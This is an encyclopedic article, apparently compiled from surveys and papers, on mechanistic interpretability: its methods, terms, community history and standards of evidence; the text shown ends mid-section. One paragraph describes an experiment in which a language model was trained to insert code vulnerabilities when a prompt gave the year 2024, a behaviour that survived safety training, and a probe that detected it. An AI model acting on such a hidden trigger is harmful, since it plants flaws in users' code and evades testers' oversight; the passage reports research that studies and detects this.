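# The mechanistic interpretability research community: its origins, methods, standards of evidence and reception

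## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and its basic terms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the computations inside it. They study networks that recognise images or, more often today, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work out which internal parts produce a given behaviour and by what steps. Many hope that such explanations will make AI systems safer, but curiosity about how the systems work also motivates the research.

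Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, offer a workable definition: mechanistic interpretability studies a model by examining its internal computations, and the parameters behind them, in relation to its behaviour. They attach two conditions. The analysis has to deal with the inside of the model, and it has to make causal claims, which means that researchers change some internal part and observe what happens to the output. A correlation between the part and the behaviour is not enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the payoff instead. For them, to understand a network is to be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. That is the more demanding standard, since a researcher can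 show that a part has a causal effect and still be unable to predict very much. (Researchers also use the word "mechanistic" itself in several senses, some of them inconsistent with each other.)

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a factor, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The factors, called weights, make up most of the network's parameters and stay the same whatever input the network receives. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, which changes with the network's input.

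Developers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error. They also write the procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose the weights. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that result, and they almost never do.

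Anyone who has a trained network's weights can inspect them and compute the network's exact output for any input. But a reader cannot interpret a weight of 0.37 between two neurons without knowing what the two neurons respond to, and a large language model has billions of weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares interpreting a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The compiled file contains every instruction the computer needs, but it lacks the names, structure and comments that would let a person see what the program is for or guess what it will do in an untested situation.

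People who study artificial networks have an advantage over those who study brains because they can record every activation, overwrite any of them and run the same input again as often as they like.

### The transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. At the end, the model produces a score for every token that might come next.

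Each position in the text has its own running list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call the running list the residual stream. If h(0) is the embedding, and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the two parts of layer k, then the stream after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) This sum is a large part of why the transformer suits mechanistic work. A researcher can split the final result into the contributions of separate components and ask how much each one mattered. Whatever one layer adds also stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

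The first part of each layer, a(k), comes from several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, then copies information from the positions with high weight. In the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", a head might carry the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model must predict the verb. A head calculates which positions to copy from separately from what to copy, so researchers can study the two calculations one at a time.

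The second part, m(k), comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the stream's size. These units are usually what researchers mean by a language model's neurons. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction between attention, which routes and combines information, and MLPs, which often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

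The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of model components that communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already contributed to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Features, circuits and superposition

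Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. In this vocabulary, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge. Some neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 activate strongly when a curve at a particular angle appears in their part of the image, and weakly for straight lines and sharp corners.

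Sometimes a single neuron matches a single feature. More generally, Olah and colleagues take a feature to be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If a layer had only two neurons, the feature "curve" might correspond to 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. An image that produced activations of 3 and 4 would then score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the feature, while an image that produced activations of 5 and 0 would score only 3. Ranking the two images by the first neuron alone would put them in the wrong order.

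The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features are directions. It appears to hold for many concepts, but Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, on which it holds for all concepts, is false for at least some models. Researchers also haven't agreed on what "feature" means. The glossary in *Zoom In* treats a feature as a quantity that depends on the input. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour connected with it. A direction could meet the first definition but not the second, because an activation can track a property that the rest of the network never uses.

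A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out some behaviour. For example, Olah and colleagues traced the inputs to a car-detecting neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 and found that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The window and wheel features, the car neuron and the weights connecting them form a small circuit. In a transformer, a circuit may also include attention heads or whole MLPs. Olah and colleagues consider it a strength that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

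Many neurons respond to a less coherent set of things than the car detector does. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. When researchers generated images to excite this neuron as much as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared element, such as a shape common to grilles and whiskers. A neuron that responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer is called polysemantic. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

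The car detector suggests why training mixes features in this way. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, though Olah and colleagues saw no reason why it could not have a dedicated car neuron. Pictures seldom contain both a car and a dog, so the two can share neurons without much confusion, which frees other neurons for other uses. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this on a large scale, representing more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. This depends on each feature being absent from most inputs, because features that were constantly present together would keep interfering with each other.

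Researchers have since reproduced superposition in a toy model. To try to undo it, they turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, however. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 (cited by Barez and colleagues).

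### Saliency maps and behavioural tests

Some older ways of explaining a network take less work than mechanistic interpretability. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel of an image according to how strongly a small change in that pixel would change the output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map may highlight the animal's head. This shows the user which pixels mattered, but not how the network used them. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that left-facing and right-facing dog heads pass through two mirrored pathways, which suppress each other before a later layer merges them. A saliency map would not reveal this mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems.

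Methods that highlight parts of the input can also be fragile. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues found that by altering an image slightly, they could change its explanation almost however they liked while leaving the network's output nearly unchanged. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites this result.

Behavioural testing treats the network as a black box, which means that testers supply inputs and record outputs without examining what happens in between. This is fast, needs no access to the weights, and can cover far more of a model's behaviour than any study of circuits has so far. However, a finite set of tests cannot show how the model arrives at its answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would look excellent on a test set of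 anglers' photographs.

In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues created the same problem deliberately. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would find nothing wrong. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, and it predicted almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour would appear. Under Barez and colleagues' two conditions, however, a probe alone is not mechanistic, because it shows only that the activations contain the information. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too.

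All this takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and Barez and colleagues recommend it only as a complement to behavioural tests.

### Why explanations are hard to check

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The third step is difficult because there is usually no known right answer to check an explanation against. An image classifier's output can be compared with labels that people have given to the photographs, but nobody has a list of what a language model's neurons do, since nobody designed them. Expert judgement is a doubtful substitute, because Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an automated system's explanations with those of human researchers in six circuit analyses and found that the human explanations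 could themselves be subjective or incomplete. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists this among the field's main problems, along with the difficulty of telling a real mechanism in the network from an interpretation that people have imposed on it. Barez and colleagues leave open the possibility that no single right answer exists, because one can describe the same circuit at several levels of detail and the choice between them is partly a matter of taste. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. They can try their methods on small models whose mechanism they already know, or test whether an explanation predicts when the model will fail and which interventions will change its behaviour. The data for such a test should differ from the data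 that suggested the explanation, since otherwise, according to *Position*, the result can be an illusion of understanding.

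## How the community formed and how it publishes

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his research from work on saliency maps. He had worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory, where many colleagues distrusted such maps. On a walk shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, takes this story from posts Olah wrote in 2024, so it relies on his memory of events several years earlier. The distrust is well documented, since several research groups had by then published evidence that saliency methods were unreliable.

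Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and others published between March 2020 and April 2021. By then Olah had started an interpretability team at OpenAI, and he used the term for the team's goal of working out how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, calls Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research programme of this kind. Amodei acknowledges that his view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

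### Distill

The Circuits thread appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah edited with Shan Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan. According to the Wikipedia article *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research established it in March 2017. Its peer-reviewed articles were web pages with interactive diagrams. The founders believed that universities undervalued explanations and visualisations because they did not look like real publications, and that a journal would let their authors earn academic credit.

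After little more than a year, Distill (2018) reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. The journal also favoured the kind of question that the Circuits researchers would later study. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) recalls Olah telling him that Distill prioritised the science of deep learning because "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss" (the error on examples held back from training).

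The articles took a long time to produce. Greydanus, who wrote about reinforcement learning, threw away his draft and started again a couple of times. Volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on some of the early submissions, redesigning diagrams and improving the prose. The journal has been on hiatus since July 2021.

The editors explained in Distill (2021) that several volunteers had burned out. Editors coached authors for weeks and then had to accept or reject their work, which was hard on both sides. Because few people had both the scientific and design skills, the editors also wrote a good share of the articles, which critics saw as self-promotion. Distill (2018) had already noted that the journal often had to bring in independent acting editors because so many people in its small community knew one another. The editors had also lost faith in the journal's original idea. They now thought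 that open-minded institutions would take good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal would not persuade conservative ones. They recommended self-publication for most articles.

### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Several of the Circuits authors had meanwhile moved to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In December 2021 they started their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explaining that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but it was on hiatus. The first batch included *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, along with exercises, rough video talks and descriptions of the team's software. The research had also shifted from networks that recognise images to networks that produce text.

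The site became the closest thing the community had to its own journal, although a single company runs it. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the site's news feed, lists 54 items from December 2021 to July 2026. Nineteen are collections of small updates, a format that began in May 2023.

### Recruits from AI safety

Language models also attracted newcomers to the field, many of whom had no background in language processing and some of whom had none in machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the newcomers were often motivated by the argument that language models posed an existential risk, which a deeper understanding might reduce. The newcomers exchanged results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where people concerned about such risks gather, and on Discord and Slack. Until mid-2023, most of the community's research circulated on these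 platforms or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication because they feared it would help companies build more dangerous systems, while others wanted more contact with academics.

In November 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis of how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence.

Newcomers could learn the methods without enrolling at a university. Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework* who later joined Google DeepMind, wrote an explainer and glossary in 2022. That year he and Joseph Bloom also released TransformerLens, a software library for recording and changing the activations of language models. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, offered coding tutorials on the main techniques. On their website, the organisers of a workshop at the International Conference on Machine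 Learning credit such materials with a significant part of the field's rapid growth (ICML, 2024). Nanda was one of the organisers, so he was partly assessing his own work, but the claim is plausible because a student with one graphics card and a tutorial could repeat a published experiment in an afternoon. Most research on large models can't be repeated so easily.

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, offered supervision to people who wanted it. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. According to MATS, its summer 2024 group had a ten-week research phase in Berkeley and worked on mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, governance and other subjects. One member of the group co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

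Charities connected with effective altruism paid for much of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe report millions in research grants from such charities and name Open Philanthropy, a grants database for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. They also mention free pizza at student societies that discussed existential risk and interpretability.

The professional core remained small. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's own team had 17 people, about a third of the total, and had hired ten people in 2023. The field-wide figure is one employer's rough guess in a recruitment notice. A count that included doctoral students and unpaid forum contributors would have been far higher.

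### The older community in language processing

Researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016. They trained probes on activations to test whether a network represented grammar, mapped which words its attention connected, and searched for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. So many of them studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, that this work got the nickname "BERTology".

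NLP researchers already had their own interpretability institutions when the mechanistic researchers arrived. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it soon became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability a track at its main conference. NLP researchers had also been through disputes that the newcomers would later repeat, such as the one over whether probing studies used proper baselines.

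The two groups overlooked each other partly because machine learning then focused mainly on images. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Tracing circuits through the weights was a departure for vision research, where saliency maps dominated, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued what NLP researchers were already doing. The mechanistic researchers kept their own reading lists when they moved to language models in 2021, and popular guides to the field often began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. NLP researchers did not read the forums, and many did not know that the other community existed.

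Mechanistic and NLP researchers noticed each other in 2023, when mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences and NLP researchers complained that some of the new results were already known. That year's BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide, where Nanda conceded that his community had not engaged with the specialised NLP venues. One obstacle was the ACL's policy on preprints, which discouraged submissions from people who were used to posting their work immediately. The ACL has since changed the policy.

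The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna in July 2024. Nanda, one of its organisers, described it in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024) as "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The organisers wrote that industry and academia still worked relatively separately, with slightly different notation and terminology, and they chose speakers and panellists from both. Olah spoke by video link, and Saphra sat on the panel.

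They accepted 93 papers. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a literature review, reports that a search of Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found 23 publications from the whole of 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960. Workshop papers are often short and unfinished, so the counts of 93 and 23 do not measure the same thing, but the gap suggests that a conventional literature search can badly underestimate the size of this field. The review also notes that databases do not list blogs and forums, and that many researchers do relevant work without using the term "mechanistic interpretability".

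A second workshop followed in 2025 at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report more than 600 attendees in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. NeurIPS (2025) lists both Nanda and Wiegreffe among the organisers. Mechanistic research has also influenced BlackboxNLP. One of the 28 full papers in its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the method that mechanistic researchers had made popular two years earlier.

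Research collaboration had begun before the Vienna workshop. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, had criticised one 2023 paper on controlling language models for ignoring about five years of earlier research. By the following spring, he, Samuel Marks, David Bau and others had written a study that built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features. Anthropic's team recommended the study to its readers.

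### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Because of this history, people use "mechanistic interpretability" to refer to both a method and a social group. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the term. A linear probing study counts as mechanistic under some of these senses but not others if the researchers never test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability | Does the untested probe count? |
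|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Barez and colleagues adopt the narrow technical sense, but some researchers would narrow it further by requiring an explanation to trace the complete causal path from the model's input to its output. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's researchers partly explained how a model that reads "ABABA" predicts "B". Their explanation used induction heads, which find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever came after it. The strictest definition would also require explaining how the model recognises a repeating pattern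 and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the early research presented as mechanistic.

The broad technical sense grew almost inevitably out of the first. Reverse engineering a network requires inspecting its parts, and the early definitions compared the work to decompiling software without specifying which methods were acceptable, so people began to apply the word to inspection alone.

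The cultural senses took longer to develop. Once mechanistic researchers had moved to language models, their methods no longer set them apart from NLP researchers. In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, without giving a strict technical definition. His classifications show the difficulty of defining the field by its methods. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper on editing facts in a language model that he credited with the technique, though Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two studies from 2020. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test its causal role. As the field later attracted money and students, NLP researchers began to use the label for their own work, which produced the broad cultural sense.

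Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers by how they entered the field, and much of their evidence for tension between the groups comes from social-media posts. Both come from the NLP side. However, they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and their account fits what the workshop organisers wrote about separate threads.

The technical meaning has loosened further since then. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a forum post for newcomers to AI safety, explains that the term used to mean reverse engineering and now covers any use of a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. People now call the original aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Readers can therefore misunderstand older claims that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model, because the writer may have meant full reverse engineering, not a probe. One commenter found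 it perverse to apply the term to probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to tighten the term again by requiring explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about the model as a whole.

### Who does the research in 2026

Anthropic's team still publishes steadily. Between April and July 2026 it published articles on representations of emotion in Claude, a method for translating activations into ordinary language, and a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on. Google DeepMind also has a team, which has since turned towards more practical goals. The proposed stricter definition has two authors, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. University researchers are now prominent too, and academics at Oxford, Tel Aviv, Berkeley and MIT helped organise the first workshop.

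Some companies and non-profit groups also specialise in interpretability or its tools. Goodfire, a start-up, dates from 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Mechanistic interpretability*. Decode Research works with Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore a model's internals. In 2025 these organisations wrote a joint account of circuits research with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, a group that develops open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that the partners divided the work to avoid duplication and checked one another's results.

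The third workshop was part of ICML 2026 in Seoul. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned its programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, so the current disagreement is about the field's goals, and its sides do not match the old division between the two communities.

### How results reach readers

When the editors of Distill closed the journal, they argued for self-publication because it is fast, allows interactive diagrams and does not force a project into the scope of an existing journal. They also thought that informal review worked better than formal review. Authors who ask colleagues for comments want to move quickly, and the colleagues want to help someone they know, whereas journal reviewers are overworked and have little reason to hurry. The editors granted that formal review can filter out weak papers, catch errors and make rival groups engage with each other's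 criticism. But they said that most papers have only a handful of readers, and that reviewers should focus on the controversial or important ones. When Distill published discussions of disputed papers, reviewers had put in orders of magnitude more effort than usual.

This argument is reasonable for the average paper, but other groups build on Anthropic's prominent articles for years, so by the editors' own reasoning those articles deserve the most careful review. Authors who choose their own reviewers are also less likely to hear from a rival. Many of these articles also concern Claude, whose weights are not public, so an outsider can try the same method on an open model but cannot repeat the original experiment.

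Anthropic's researchers ask readers to treat the shorter updates like the remarks of a colleague who shares preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeats this warning in the same words as the April 2024 edition, but readers can forget it when they cite a result. In the April 2024 edition, the team published the recipe it was then using to train sparse autoencoders, including the learning rate and batch size, and said it had not tested every choice separately. Few journals would print such details, but they could save another group weeks of trial and error. The same edition contains an essay by Tom Henighan on caloric, the imaginary fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. He argues that superposition may also turn out to be wrong but still lead to useful discoveries, as the caloric theory did.

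Negative results also come out this way, though they are easy to miss. In June 2022 Anthropic's team presented the softmax linear unit, an activation function that made more of a model's neurons correspond to concepts people could understand. In the April 2024 edition, the team mentioned in half a sentence, within a notice about a new working group, that it no longer thought this was the right approach. The organisers in Vienna tried to make such findings more visible by inviting "rigorous negative results" as a type of submission. They also made the workshop non-archival, so a paper accepted there can still go to a journal or conference. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) kept this rule and welcomed work at any stage. Researchers therefore get criticism early, but a workshop paper may not be the final version of a claim.

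Sharing code is the norm with the clearest benefit. In March 2025, Anthropic described a method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. Participants in its fellowship programme then worked with Decode Research on an open-source version. Users can apply this version to popular open models and explore the resulting graphs on Neuronpedia, according to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*. Other groups could then test the method without rebuilding it from a written description. But a library that everyone uses can also spread a bug or a questionable default setting to many papers, and it draws attention towards the models it supports.

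Researchers in this field also publish problems they haven't solved. Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems* covers the whole field. On a smaller scale, Olah and three colleagues proposed in the April 2024 update that sparse autoencoder training should limit how much of the model's output each feature affects, as well as how many features are active at once. They gave a formula but had tried the method only briefly, on a one-layer model, and did not expect to return to it for months, so they offered it to anyone interested.

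This gives newcomers somewhere to start, but it also lets a few well-known researchers decide what many others work on. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes the whole community's focus. Its team published promising results with sparse autoencoders in October 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count eleven follow-up projects in 2024 alone. A basic flaw in the method would have affected much of the field's work.

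Many newcomers begin with small models, which cost little to run and are simple enough to study closely in a ten-week programme. The organisers of the Vienna workshop acknowledged the usual objection that the field relies on "cherry-picked, toy tasks", and asked for cases in which mechanistic methods beat strong alternatives such as fine-tuning in a fair comparison. Small models are still useful for checking a method against a known answer. One of the five papers that won a prize or an honourable mention at the workshop used models trained on board games to measure progress with sparse autoencoders.

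## Evidence from reading single neurons, in 2020 and again in 2026

The most direct way to study a network is to pick one neuron and work out what makes it activate. Interpretability researchers began with this method but mostly stopped using it on language models around 2023. They returned to it in 2025 and 2026, when several groups reported that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had believed.

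A researcher starts by running a large collection of images or texts through the network and keeping the inputs that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty photographs all contain wheels, the neuron may detect wheels. But photographs of wheels usually also contain road, bodywork and shadow, so the researcher can't tell from the photographs alone which of these features the neuron responds to.

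For image networks, researchers can also synthesise an input, a technique known as feature visualisation. A program starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this many times. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. On its own, it tends to produce static that activates the neuron but is meaningless to people. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore also moved, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after these changes survived. The result is usually a dreamlike picture full of repeated shapes. If it contains wheels but no road, the neuron is probably responding to the wheels.

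The researcher then proposes a meaning and tests it on inputs that weren't used to come up with it. For example, a wheel detector should fire for a wheel on a white background but not for a car with its wheels cropped out. With language models, researchers mostly skip the synthesis step, because text consists of separate tokens that a program can't adjust by small amounts.

### Curve detectors

*Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, made three claims, which Olah and colleagues called speculative. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the last claim universality. Their most thorough case for the first claim concerned a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves, each at its own angle. They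 gave seven arguments:

1. Images synthesised to excite these neurons reliably contain curves.
2. The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle. Photographs that excite them moderately contain imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. The neurons respond as expected to artificial curves with varied angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
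4. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle took over.
5. The weights leading into the neurons form a procedure for detecting curves that a person can read.
6. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers wrote their own weights for a curve detector, following the procedure they had read, and the copy behaved much like the original.

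The first four arguments depend on which inputs the researchers tried, so they could miss a rare second meaning. The fifth has less of this problem because the same weights apply to every input, so a second cause of firing would have to show up in them. Olah and colleagues found no second cause in the weights, but there were many small weights they didn't understand, and they did not rule out that something rare besides curves could also excite the neurons.

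Curves are also unusually convenient to study. A researcher can draw one at any angle and know exactly how the detector should respond, but nobody can produce every variety of sarcasm or legal reasoning.

The evidence for universality was weaker. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and called this evidence anecdotal.

The same essay contained a counterexample, a neuron that fired for cat faces, car fronts and cats' legs. This neuron, 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e), became the field's standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Three years later, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, still used it to explain why nobody could understand a network by going through its neurons one at a time.

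### Early doubts about the method

Two groups soon tested whether the basic steps were reliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the collection step in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They compared the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in Google's language model BERT across four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. A neuron's top sentences within one source often shared an obvious theme, but the theme could change completely with the source.

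The researchers traced part of the illusion to the datasets. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so the ones that activate a neuron most strongly tend to resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. Weighted combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. Someone who used only Wikipedia would have chosen a clear but wrong label, so they recommended testing every proposed meaning on several datasets.

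Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the synthesis step in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They showed people reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, then two new photographs, and asked which photograph would excite the unit more. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. People who had seen synthesised images got 82% right, and people who had seen photographs got 92%. Feature visualisation therefore helped, but less than the simpler alternative. (The test favoured photographs somewhat, since the participants were also judging photographs.)

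In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Supporters of feature visualisation could argue that this is the method's real advantage. Participants predicted how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. Synthesised images helped a little compared with no reference images, but offered no substantial advantage over photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was then almost ten years old.

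These studies count against the practice of labeling a neuron after looking at one set of top examples. None of them undermines the curve detector findings, which rested on seven kinds of evidence, but such extensive testing is much less common.

### GPT-4 labels 307,200 neurons

Nobody could study every neuron in a language model as closely as researchers had studied the curve detectors. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work. They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

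For each neuron, the researchers gave GPT-4 several short texts that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some new texts, and it estimated the neuron's activation at every token. Some of the new texts were among those that activated the neuron most, and others were random.

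The score is the correlation between the estimated and the real activations over all these tokens. If the explanation is "words about weddings", GPT-4 might estimate 8 for "bride" and 0 for "the". Those estimates are good if the real activations are 9 and 0, but the correlation drops if the neuron also fires strongly for "ring" in a report on a boxing match. A score of 1 means the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the real activations that the explanation accounts for, so a score of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half (0.49).

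By that standard, GPT-4's explanations accounted for about half or more of the variation in only 5,203 neurons (1.7%). People whom OpenAI hired to write explanations also scored poorly, which suggests that GPT-4's writing was not the only problem. Explanations tended to be worse in later layers.

Even the good scores were open to doubt. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues held GPT-4's most confident explanations to a stricter standard, requiring each neuron to activate for all the texts that fit its explanation and for no others. They found high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts the neurons supposedly represented.

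The 1.7% figure made researchers more pessimistic because it fit what they already suspected. If networks store more features than they have neurons, most neurons should look like mixtures of features, and most did. In another 2023 study, Anthropic's team scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for how interpretable they were, and the median neuron scored 0. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which replace the neurons with a learned list of directions.

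But a low score can have several causes. The neuron may respond to unrelated things, GPT-4 may have missed what its inputs have in common, or GPT-4 may have found the right explanation but failed to predict the neuron's activations from it. OpenAI's method could not easily separate these possibilities, and the first got most of the attention.

### Neurons as parts of circuits

Neurons first regained some credibility in research on circuits. Most researchers tracing circuits in language models had come to use features from sparse autoencoders because they assumed neurons were unsuitable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

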